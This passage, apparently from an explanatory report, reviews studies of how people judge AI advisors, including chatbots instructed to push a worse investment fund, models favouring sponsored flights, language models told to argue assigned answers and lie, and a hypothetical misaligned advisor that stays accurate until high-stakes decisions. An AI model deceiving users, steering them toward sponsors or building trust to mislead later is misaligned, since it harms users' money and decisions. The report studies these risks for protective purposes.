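| Professional advisor, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot with no disclosed interest raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one.

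### The warning that made no difference

Greubel and colleagues expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical, but it had no measurable effect. When the chatbot promoted the dominated fund, investors who knew of the bank's interest chose correctly 0.8 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The margin of error is wide enough that, for every hundred investors, the disclosure could have led about nine more to choose correctly or seven more to choose wrongly. When asked how much the advice had influenced them, both chatbot groups gave an average answer of 3.4 on a five-point scale.

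The result is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems, partly because very little money was at stake. Averaged over the possible movements of the index, choosing the dominated fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence, out of average earnings of £4.46. In a real pension, a small difference in fees compounds for decades and can cost thousands of pounds. Investors with that much at stake might take a warning more seriously.

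Kindness could also have hidden some of the effect. Investors knew that their choice might earn another participant a bonus, so anyone who guessed that the chatbot was promoting the fund that paid it could have followed the advice to help that participant. If some investors did this while others became suspicious, the two reactions would have partly cancelled out.

However, investors in the experiment did not face the problem that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found, in which advisors push harder after disclosing a conflict of interest. The chatbot had the same instructions to promote a fund whether or not investors knew about the bonus. The labelled and unlabelled chatbots in the bookshop also had the same instructions to persuade. But a company whose sales fell after it added a warning could rewrite its chatbot's instructions until sales recovered.

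Investors who became suspicious could learn little more by questioning the chatbot. If they asked about the bank's payment, it was instructed to say that it had no information about the exact amount or structure. This was true, but the chatbot had been told which fund to promote, which was what investors needed to know.

The study measured whether investors followed the advice and whether they chose well, but not whether they could tell which fund the bank wanted them to choose. The closing questionnaire asked about their confidence, their satisfaction and the influence of the advice, but did not ask them to identify that fund. Some investors may have guessed it correctly and followed the advice anyway.

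### Human advisors in the same task

The bank's chatbot influenced investors' choices more than ordinary people did, in both directions. It raised the rate of correct choices by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and lowered it by 13.6 points when promoting the dominated one. Professional advisors were in between. Only 200 investors talked with a professional, so the gap between professionals and the chatbot is uncertain, especially for the dominated fund, where it was under four points.

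Most investors sent only one message, whether their advisor was the chatbot or a human, so longer conversations don't explain the chatbot's advantage. Both kinds of advisor also relied mainly on the fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without telling it who the advisor was. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. The difference in success was about 12 points overall, but only about 2 among conversations with similar ratings.

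GPT-5 mini was rating its own work here and may have rated its own style higher. But the gap also almost disappeared when a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did the rating. The chatbot probably argued its case better, although the experiment cannot rule out that investors gave its advice more credit because it came from an AI.

### Investors who would have chosen well alone

Results differed greatly between investors who paid in small amounts and those who paid in large ones, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results for the chatbot with no disclosed interest. Its last column applies the earlier break-even formula, treating every wrong choice as equally bad.

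| | Right without advice | Right when chatbot promotes the better fund | Right when chatbot promotes the dominated fund | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 66 units or less (A is better) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |
| Paid in 67 units or more (B is better) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |

The large investors' break-even probability is much higher because almost nine in ten of them would have chosen correctly without help. The chatbot still persuaded about half of them to choose the worse fund.

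The large investors' correct choices don't make them experts, though. Without advice, 88 percent of them chose fund B, but so did 72 percent of the small investors, for whom it was the wrong choice. Most people in both groups seem to have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues suspect, and that rule happened to be right for large payments. People who are right for a poor reason may be easy to talk out of their choice, because they have no answer when an advisor points to the other fee.

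Large investors scored somewhat higher on financial literacy. But the experiment cannot show whether someone who had done the calculation would have resisted the chatbot, because that person would have known that one fund paid more however the market performed and would have had little need for advice.

### What the warning leaves out

The investor who learns that the bank has a conflict of interest still has to choose between A and B. Each fund has one lower fee, so the chatbot can make a true argument for either. It can say that A takes less from every payment, or that B takes less at the end. An aligned advisor would make the same argument if it favoured the better fund. The investor therefore can't tell from the argument or the disclosure whether the argument is enough to decide which fund is better.

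A general warning can at most make people follow all of the advisor's recommendations less. Suppose a blunter warning had halved the chatbot's influence. The benefit of a good recommendation would have fallen from 23.6 to 11.8 points, and the harm of a bad one from 29.3 to about 14.7. If the chatbot promoted each fund half the time, its average effect on investors' correct choices would have gone from −2.9 to −1.4 points, an improvement of less than two points.

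The same warning would be much more useful if the bank's interest usually conflicted with the customer's. If the chatbot promoted the dominated fund nine times in ten, halving its influence would save 12 points. To judge how suspicious to be, customers would have to know how often the two interests conflict, and they can't learn that from a statement that the bank earns a bonus.

It would be more useful for the bank to disclose instead that it earns more from fund B, because a customer could then give more weight to a recommendation of A, which goes against the bank's interest. But a recommendation of B could still be right. Of the 2,100 investors in the four main groups, 1,203 had chosen a payment that made B the better fund. If all 2,100 had avoided B because of the disclosure, 57 percent would have ended up with the dominated fund. Advice that goes against the advisor's interest can also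 be bad. The Indian insurance agents sometimes recommended the unsuitable policy even though the suitable one would have paid them more.

By contrast, an investor who calculates (x − 2) × 0.91 and (x − 6) × 0.97 can ignore the bank's motives. But the investor has to know which calculation to do, and people often turn to an advisor because they don't know that.

### Recognizing a misleading source

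In the fund experiment, investors knew about a conflict of interest but had no evidence that anyone was misleading them. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) tested how people use information from a source that is trying to mislead them. Participants guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. The clues came from a helpful source, from one that picked them at random, or from one of two sources that tried to mislead but could not lie. Some participants read a description of the source first, while others had to judge it from its clues.

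True clues can mislead, for example when each clue is a point inside the rectangle. A helpful source would mark two opposite corners, and the participant could draw the rectangle exactly. A misleading one might mark two points close together in the middle, which suggests a much smaller rectangle. A participant who knows that the source is misleading can infer that the rectangle is probably not small, but the clues don't show how far it extends in each direction. Participants can do the opposite of what the source wants only when there is a single opposite, as in the earlier example with two doors.

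Participants learned efficiently from the helpful source, even without a description. They usually recognized when a source was unhelpful, but had trouble working out how misleading sources chose their clues and adjusting their own guesses to account for this. Alister and colleagues compared participants' guesses with those of a statistical model that draws the best possible conclusions from each kind of source. People tended to assume that a source was helpful unless they got explicit feedback, and even then they adjusted less than the model did.

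This separates detection from decision quality more clearly than the chatbot experiments do. The game is far simpler than a conversation about pensions, and its sources could not flatter, argue or answer questions. But people who struggle to correct for misleading points on a rectangle will probably find it no easier to correct for a misleading account of fund fees.

### Advertising in chatbots

The same conflict of interest now exists in products that hundreds of millions of people use. Tang and Shin (2026) report in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that Microsoft began running ads in its chatbot in 2023, and that Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026, OpenAI was rolling out ads in ChatGPT and had said it would not let them alter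 the chatbot's replies.

OpenAI's rule distinguishes an ad shown alongside a reply from a reply that is itself an ad. If the company follows the rule, users face the familiar problem of ignoring a banner ad, but they cannot tell from their own conversations whether it does. A chatbot may recommend an advertiser's running shoes because they are good shoes. Under the rule, it would have to make the same recommendation if the shoe company had never bought an ad.

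Tang and Shin tested how people respond to ads in a chatbot's replies. They gave 179 people everyday tasks to complete with an ordinary chatbot, one that worked undisclosed ads into its answers, or one that clearly labelled its sponsored suggestions. For example, the advertising chatbot would suggest a particular calorie-tracking app when asked for a diet and exercise plan. Half of the people shown labelled ads said they had not noticed any advertising. Many participants preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful, although the ads made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks.

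Tang and Shin advise users to look for labels, little-known brands and sudden changes of tone. These are reasonable ways to spot an ad but are less useful for judging one, because a little-known brand may be the best choice and a famous one may have paid to appear.

### Do models favour the sponsor?

Whether a conflict of interest harms users also depends on how the model handles it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as a flight-booking assistant for simulated customers. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they did so more often for customers who seemed well off (64 percent) than for those who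 seemed poor (49 percent).

In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model still brought up a sponsored flight and, if so, how the model described it. The table gives averages across customers and settings for four of the models.

| | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | Did not say that it was sponsored |
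|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

*The last two columns cover only the conversations in which the model brought up a sponsored alternative.*

Of the four models, the one that favoured sponsors most was also the most open about them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed a sponsorship, but it seldom gave the sponsor any advantage. A customer who trusted whichever assistant disclosed its sponsors would therefore have chosen the most biased one. Four models is a small sample, and newer ones have since replaced them, but they show that a model that discloses a conflict of interest isn't necessarily better at resisting it.

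None of the models made false statements about the flights, so a user who checked every statement would have found nothing wrong, as with the conspiracy theories. Some models left out prices, but these were mostly weaker models.

Making companies publish the instructions they give their chatbots would not be enough to keep users safe, because someone has to test a model to learn how it behaves under a conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues tried telling models to act only in the customer's interest. This reduced sponsored recommendations in most models, though often not to zero. But GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more after being told this, often more than 90 percent of the time. Someone who had read the instructions would have trusted these two models more even though their advice had become worse.

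### Checking the recommendation instead of warning the customer

European law also relies partly on disclosure. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI but, as Greubel and colleagues point out, not whose interests the AI serves. Financial law goes further. A firm that gives personal investment advice must act in the client's best interest, whether the advice comes from a person or a chatbot. The firm may not pay its staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies when a firm programs a chatbot to favour a product.

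They also propose that firms screen recommendations for dominated products, such as a fund that offers the same benefits as another but always pays less. The chatbot should not recommend such a product unless the firm can document a reason specific to that client. The customer then doesn't have to notice anything. In their experiment, a few lines of code could have blocked every bad recommendation.

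Customer ratings could help banks decide which advice to investigate. Investors with the undisclosed chatbot rated its advice 4.1 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.8 when it promoted the dominated one. A bank with thousands of customers could detect a difference of that size.

The screen works only when one product is worse than another in every respect that matters. The Indian whole life policies would often fail it, but many of the funds in the American audit might not. An actively managed fund holds different shares from an index fund and will do better in some years, so it isn't worse in every respect, even if most clients would be better off without it. An advisor with a financial interest could still promote such products without the screen catching them.

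## Learning from an advisor's past accuracy

A customer who cannot tell whether a product is dominated may still know how the advisor's earlier recommendations turned out. Suppose an aligned advisor gets one question in five wrong, a misaligned one gets four in five wrong, and the user starts out 80 percent sure that the advisor is aligned, which is odds of 4 to 1. A misaligned advisor is four times as likely to get a given question wrong, so each wrong answer divides the odds by four.

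| Wrong answers in a row | Odds that the advisor is aligned | Probability, if the user learns the answers were wrong | Probability, if the user never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 to 16 | 6% | 80% |
| 4 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | 80% |

If good advice gains the user $300 and bad advice loses $700, as in the earlier example, the break-even probability is 70 percent. A single known error is then enough reason to stop following this advisor.

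The last column stays the same because the user has seen only four answers with plausible reasons, which either kind of advisor could have given. Users therefore usually need *ground-truth feedback* to learn from an advisor's record, meaning that they are told the right answer after they decide.

### Five conversations with the same advisor

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way from conversations with an AI. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. (It goes down.) Many of the questions have counterintuitive answers, and participants in the first two experiments got only 49 percent right.

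Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answer afterwards. The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, and to lie if that helped. Participants knew that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it had been told what to argue for.

In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. These conversations covered questions the participant had answered with especially high confidence, getting two right and two wrong. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

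| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each conversation | Advisor | Confidence in own answer to the fifth question | Switches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | GPT-4.5 | 21% | 40% |
| 2 | 128 | No | GPT-4.5 | 23% | About 39% |
| 3 | 420 | For half, at random | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | 95% | 3% |
| 4 | 386, of whom 263 received advice | Yes | GPT-5 or another participant | 90% | About 5% |

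The chance figures use the (1 − c)/2 formula described earlier, so they are much lower where participants felt confident.

### What feedback changed

The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
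| Experiment 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human advisor, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback, they relied much less on an advisor that had been wrong. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, so feedback might not have caused the difference. The third experiment removed this doubt by assigning feedback at random, and it gave the same result.

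People trusted a good advisor from the start. GPT-5 won 83 percent of the disagreements in participants' first conversation with it, which left little room for trust to grow. Feedback mainly reduced trust in advisors that turned out to be unreliable.

Seeing an advisor fail did not remove all of its influence. In the first experiment, 61 percent of participants still switched to the answer of an advisor they had just seen fail four times, well above the 40 percent expected by chance. They had rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. Since they had almost no idea of the answer themselves, an unreliable advisor may have seemed better than none.

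Following the advisor did participants little harm. Their average accuracy on the fifth question went from 51 to 47 percent. The advisor's answer was right for about half of them, whatever its record, so average accuracy would have stayed at about 50 percent whether everybody switched or nobody did. The third experiment tests decision quality better because every participant had first answered the fifth question correctly and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Accuracy on that question fell from 100 to 71 percent across all groups.

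### Hints and human advisors

Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. Of these participants, 17 percent switched answers, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. A good record made hints more persuasive too, and on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that it helped hints less than conversations. People seem to have used the record without needing to build a relationship with the advisor.

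That makes the results for human advisors surprising. A good record raised GPT-5's success from 55 to 90 percent, but made no reliable difference for human advisors. A general preference for AI probably doesn't explain this gap, because participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, and those with a human advisor guessed no better than chance whether it was a human or an AI.

A better explanation is that the human advisors often explained right answers badly. The researchers had assigned them their positions too, and they made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations where they defended the right answer, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Somebody who hears this and then learns that the answer was right may think the advisor was just lucky. If so, fluent advisors get more credit for being right than less fluent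 ones with the same record.

### Judging an advisor by one's own knowledge

Earlier research on human and simulated advisors was more encouraging about learning without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger had people estimate the dates of historical events after an advisor gave them a best guess and a range. According to Jones and colleagues, participants could adjust to the advisor's quality without being told the correct dates. A very wide range suggests that the advisor is unsure, and a date as wrong as 1450 for the US constitution shows that the advisor knows little about it. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain, which fits how trust changed in the AI experiments.

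Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied a more general method. People can check whether an advisor agrees with them, and give most weight to the cases in which they were sure of their own answer. On two-option questions, if the user is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

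ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and were right about 70 percent of the time. By the formula, an advisor who is right 80 percent of the time agrees with such a person on 62 percent of questions, and one who is right 60 percent of the time agrees on 54 percent. The more accurate advisors had more influence on participants, including those who got no feedback on individual answers.

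The same formula helps explain why people learned so little from the AI advisors. Jones and colleagues' participants were right about half the time, and when a is one half, the agreement rate is 50 percent whatever b is. The researchers also arranged for every advisor to agree with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. A participant who judged advisors by how often they agreed with his or her confident answers would have found the always-right and always-wrong advisors equally good. Participants also met each AI advisor five times, compared with about a hundred times in the dots experiment.

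But people with the AI advisors could also judge the arguments, which helped them somewhat. In the second experiment, the always-right advisor won 83 percent of disagreements in the first four conversations without feedback, and the always-wrong advisor won 53 percent. Participants often resisted false answers but later trusted the advisor that had given them. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

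Judging advisors by agreement can also make inaccurate advisors seem competent. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separately varied how often each advisor was right and how often it agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisors' competence followed agreement, not accuracy. A misaligned advisor could exploit this by endorsing the user's mistakes. It would gain a reputation for competence and lose nothing, because the user would have made those mistakes anyway.

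### Wrong answers that raise confidence

People can compare advice with their own view only if they have formed one before the advice arrives. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows what can happen when people consult an AI first. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

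In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3 percent. When no money was at stake, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Yet confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the third main study, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, with a reminder before every question. The payments reduced how often people consulted the AI and raised their accuracy from 11 to 16 percent. Participants with AI still declined only 8 percent of questions, while those with the same payments but no AI declined 41 percent. On these figures, the average participant with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant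 without it lost about 3 cents.

The AI made honest errors, on questions chosen to produce them, so the experiments don't measure how often people get bad advice in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right. But a user who feels 76 percent sure because of the AI's advice cannot use that confidence to judge the AI.

Professional training may not prevent this. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and the students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Experienced doctors might have done better.

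### Mistaken or instructed to mislead?

After the fifth conversation, Jones and colleagues asked participants how often the advisor had been wrong. The table gives the average answers from the first experiment, on seven-point scales, along with the separate ratings of error and intent described earlier.

| | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was wrong | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
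| It was mistaken | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| It was instructed to mislead | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

Participants with feedback had a fairly good idea of how often the advisor was wrong. But as the errors increased, they found both explanations more likely by about the same amount, even though a consent form had told them the study involved some deception.

Users often can't tell from a record of errors which of the two explanations is right. Suppose the user in the opening example thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the advisor is aligned and well informed, a 10 percent chance that it is aligned but badly informed, and a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned. Advisors of the last two kinds both get four questions in five wrong. After four known errors, the probability that the advisor is aligned and well informed falls to 1.5 percent, and the other two probabilities rise to 49 percent each.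 The user has learned not to follow the advice, but has no more evidence than before about whether a bad advisor is badly informed or misaligned.

Participants had slightly more evidence than this. An advisor that knew nothing and guessed between two options would get four in a row wrong only one time in 16, so four wrong answers should count as evidence against simple ignorance. They are weaker evidence against the advisor believing common misconceptions, because people tend to get this kind of question wrong.

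The experiments can't show whether participants could have recognized an honest but incompetent advisor, because every advisor was following instructions to argue for an assigned answer. To measure detection properly, researchers would have to give some participants an advisor that made the same errors in good faith and compare the ratings. There are hints that people would notice something. In the third experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong conversational advisor as more deceptive than the always-right one, though they followed it no less. In the second experiment, participants without feedback did not rate the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive.

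What people already believe about an advisor can also affect whether they think its advice is honest. In an experiment in Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, 17 people estimated historical dates with two advisors whose advice came from the same random process. The instructions described one as giving the best advice it could and the other as sometimes trying to lead people away from the right answer. Participants rated the first advisor's advice as honest almost twice as often. Even among advice they rated as honest, they gave more weight to the first advisor's. The sample is very small, but an earlier version of the experiment had the same result.

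Whether an advisor's wrong answer was a mistake or deliberate affects how much a user should trust its other answers. Someone who thinks an advisor is merely bad at physics will reasonably keep asking it about contracts. But a misaligned advisor may give good answers about contracts so that the user will trust a bad one later. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake signs of misalignment for innocent errors and not become cautious enough.

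### Confident people and the truth

Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that there was no consistent advantage because these people were unsure. Jones and colleagues pooled participants' first conversations from all four experiments with their fifth conversations from the first, second and fourth experiments, and estimated how often a language model would change a participant's answer.

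| Confidence in own answer | Switches from a right answer to a wrong one | Switches from a wrong answer to a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

When people were 50 percent confident in their answer, arguments for the truth had an advantage of only about one percentage point. At 90 percent confidence, the advantage was about 17 points. It grew almost entirely because confidence made people who were right harder to persuade. Confidence had much less effect on people who were wrong.

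This suggests that confident people who were right often had reasons that stood up to an argument. The results for hints are consistent with this. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, participants without feedback who got a bare hint accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones (32 percent compared with 25 percent). In conversation, they accepted 48 percent of false answers and 81 percent of true ones. They seem to have needed to hear the case for an answer, and perhaps to question it, before they could find the flaw in a false one.

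This protection is limited because people mostly ask for advice when they aren't confident. They were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong. The advantage may also depend on which answer the model would give if asked neutrally, rather than on which answer is true. A language model that defends a false answer is usually arguing against the answer it would otherwise give, and may do so less well. An advisor that would give the false answer even when asked neutrally might not have this handicap.

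Human advisors won 65 percent of final disagreements when defending the truth and 33 percent when defending a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 percent. The drop was larger for humans, at 32 points compared with 15, but that difference could be due to chance. Even so, people would be unwise to expect an AI to give itself away as a nervous human liar might.

Across the experiments, language models openly abandoned their assigned answer in 8 percent of the conversations in which it was false, and in only one of the 1,467 conversations in which it was true. Almost nothing else an advisor did was such good evidence that its assigned answer was false. This sign seems to be disappearing already, since GPT-5 never openly abandoned its answer in 702 conversations. That is partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave in most often, though GPT-4.5 still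 gave in sometimes on the questions they kept.

### Advisors that save their lies

The update at the start assumed that a misaligned advisor is wrong equally often on every question. A record is much less informative about an advisor that behaves as in Sobel's model. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an advisor is aligned, a 5 percent chance that it misleads people on one question in ten, chosen at random, and a 5 percent chance that it misleads them only on decisions worth more than $10,000. Apart from these misleading answers, all three kinds of advisor answer everyday questions correctly.

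After a hundred right answers to everyday questions, the user can practically rule out the advisor that misleads at random, which would answer them all correctly only about once in 38,000 attempts. The probability that the advisor is aligned rises to 94.7 percent. More right answers to everyday questions don't raise it further, because the advisor that saves its lies would also get them all right. The probability of that advisor rises slightly, from 5 to 5.3 percent.

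The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing such an advisor. One advisor gave four correct answers and then argued for a false one. Among participants who had received feedback, 67 percent abandoned their own correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had not. When the advisor had been wrong all along, feedback reduced the harm from 48 to 21 percent, about as much as it increased the harm from the advisor that had been right until then. Each group had only around 50 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

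In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people three rounds of questions about short videos. One group had an AI assistant that answered accurately for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. In the third round, people in this group who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20 percent of their answers right, about 30 percentage points less than people without AI who had not watched it either. Their confidence stayed close to that of people without AI.

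That study can't show that the two good rounds caused the trust, because no group met the deceptive assistant in the first round. People readily believed GPT-5 in their first conversation with it, so many might have been misled just as easily without the good rounds. A misaligned advisor may therefore only need to keep the trust people start with.

Ordinary life also tends to provide feedback on the wrong questions. A user soon learns whether a train left when the chatbot said it would, but it takes decades to find out whether its pension advice was good. Even then, the result depends on the markets, the user's career and much else. The record a person can collect alone will therefore mostly cover questions that a patient advisor would have answered honestly even if it meant to mislead them later.

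Combining many users' results could provide some of the evidence that one person lacks. A person chooses a pension only once or twice, but a regulator could examine what the same advisor recommended to ten thousand people and compare the fees without waiting for them to retire. This would reveal an advisor that misleads people about pensions in general, but perhaps not one that misleads only a few wealthy customers.

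Any such record also covers only one model, and companies replace their models often. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people far less, but when defending a false answer it made misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations, up from 66 percent. Flattery would therefore have been a poor warning sign for users who had learned to be suspicious of it.

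## Checking an answer by independent research

A user who can check an answer directly doesn't need to know the advisor's track record or aims. An investor who compares the funds' fees can reject the worse fund the first time a chatbot recommends it. Checking therefore seems like the natural way to guard against an advisor that gives good advice until the stakes are high.

Checking an answer by independent research takes time, evidence that the user can get without the advisor, and enough knowledge to recognize when that evidence contradicts the answer. Suppose the question is how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The two possible translations differ in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and a beginner can learn from an online dictionary in minutes that *krixa* means to cry out, yell or howl. If the question is instead whether a court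 would admit a certain statement as evidence, a layperson can easily find the rule against hearsay and its exceptions, but may not notice that the facts of the case fall just outside the exception the advisor relies on.

### Twenty minutes per question

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions of both kinds. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom received 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without chatbots, and revised their estimates again. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

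For each answer, half of the participants also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. For the funeral sentence, one of these was what *klaku* means. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), adds a group of ten people who did their research without help from AI.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers, accepted without research | 75% |
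| Research without AI | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then research | 73% |

Each participant spent up to 16 hours on research and was no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer without reading it. The difference between the groups with and without research questions could easily be due to chance.

Participants corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes, but they must have given up about as many right answers. If they corrected four of the 12 wrong answers, for example, they also abandoned four or five of the 36 right ones. Rejecting a third of the wrong answers and an eighth of the right ones takes some ability to tell them apart, but it doesn't raise the score, because right answers were three times as common. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than losing a right one, as it might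 with an advisor that misleads only on important decisions.

Scores also varied more among the ten people without AI than among the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, better than all 106. Two others scored 50 and 58 percent, worse than nearly all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own 75 percent, but the evidence for this is weak because the group without AI had only ten people and was not part of the randomized comparison.

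### More confident in wrong answers

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that fits what one already believes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information against it. The two are hard to separate here because participants already believed that the machine was probably right.

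Becoming more confident after a fruitless search can be reasonable. Suppose an answer is 75 percent likely to be right, and research exposes a wrong answer one time in five but never casts doubt on a right one. A user who finds nothing against the answer should then be 79 percent confident in it. But of 100 users with a wrong answer, 20 would find the error and drop to zero confidence, so the group's average would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the experiment the average rose, so participants either gave too much weight to finding nothing or found material that supported the wrong answer.

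Their explanations suggest that many gave too much weight to finding no evidence against the AI's answer. One found no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants also became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of an answer. A legal answer might state the hearsay rule and its exceptions correctly, then apply the wrong exception. A user who confirms the rule and the exceptions has checked nearly every sentence except the one containing the mistake. GPT-4 made such mistakes by accident, but a misaligned advisor could make them on purpose.

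The research still helped somewhat. By the end of it, participants had moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. Those without research questions increased the odds they gave to its answer by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

The research questions weakened this difference, because people who had them moved just as far towards wrong answers but less far towards right ones. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55 percent. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful question, but participants couldn't know which. Earlier participants scored slightly lower with this help (72 percent) than without it (74 percent). This disadvantage disappeared after the researchers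 changed the instructions and added the bonus.

Letting an advisor plan the investigation of its own answer is also risky. Even when GPT-4 was trying to expose its mistakes, it often missed them. A misaligned advisor could suggest six sensible questions on which it was right.

### Questioning the model instead

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss four questions each with the older model GPT-3.5. Participants could question it freely but could not look anything up. They got 55 percent right before the conversation and 69 percent after it. The second score was reliably lower than the 75 percent the model scored alone. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73 percent. The arguments seemed to help mainly where the model's own answer was wrong, which gives some support for having two advisors argue opposite sides.

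Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. The transcripts show that in 20 of these cases the model argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The rest included slips, one person who already knew the answer and one who cheated.

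Looking for contradictions is a reasonable way to find an honest model's mistakes, since an unsure model often answers differently when someone rephrases the question. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would probably fail against a competent deceiver, which would keep its answers consistent. It would also fail with a model that was consistently wrong.

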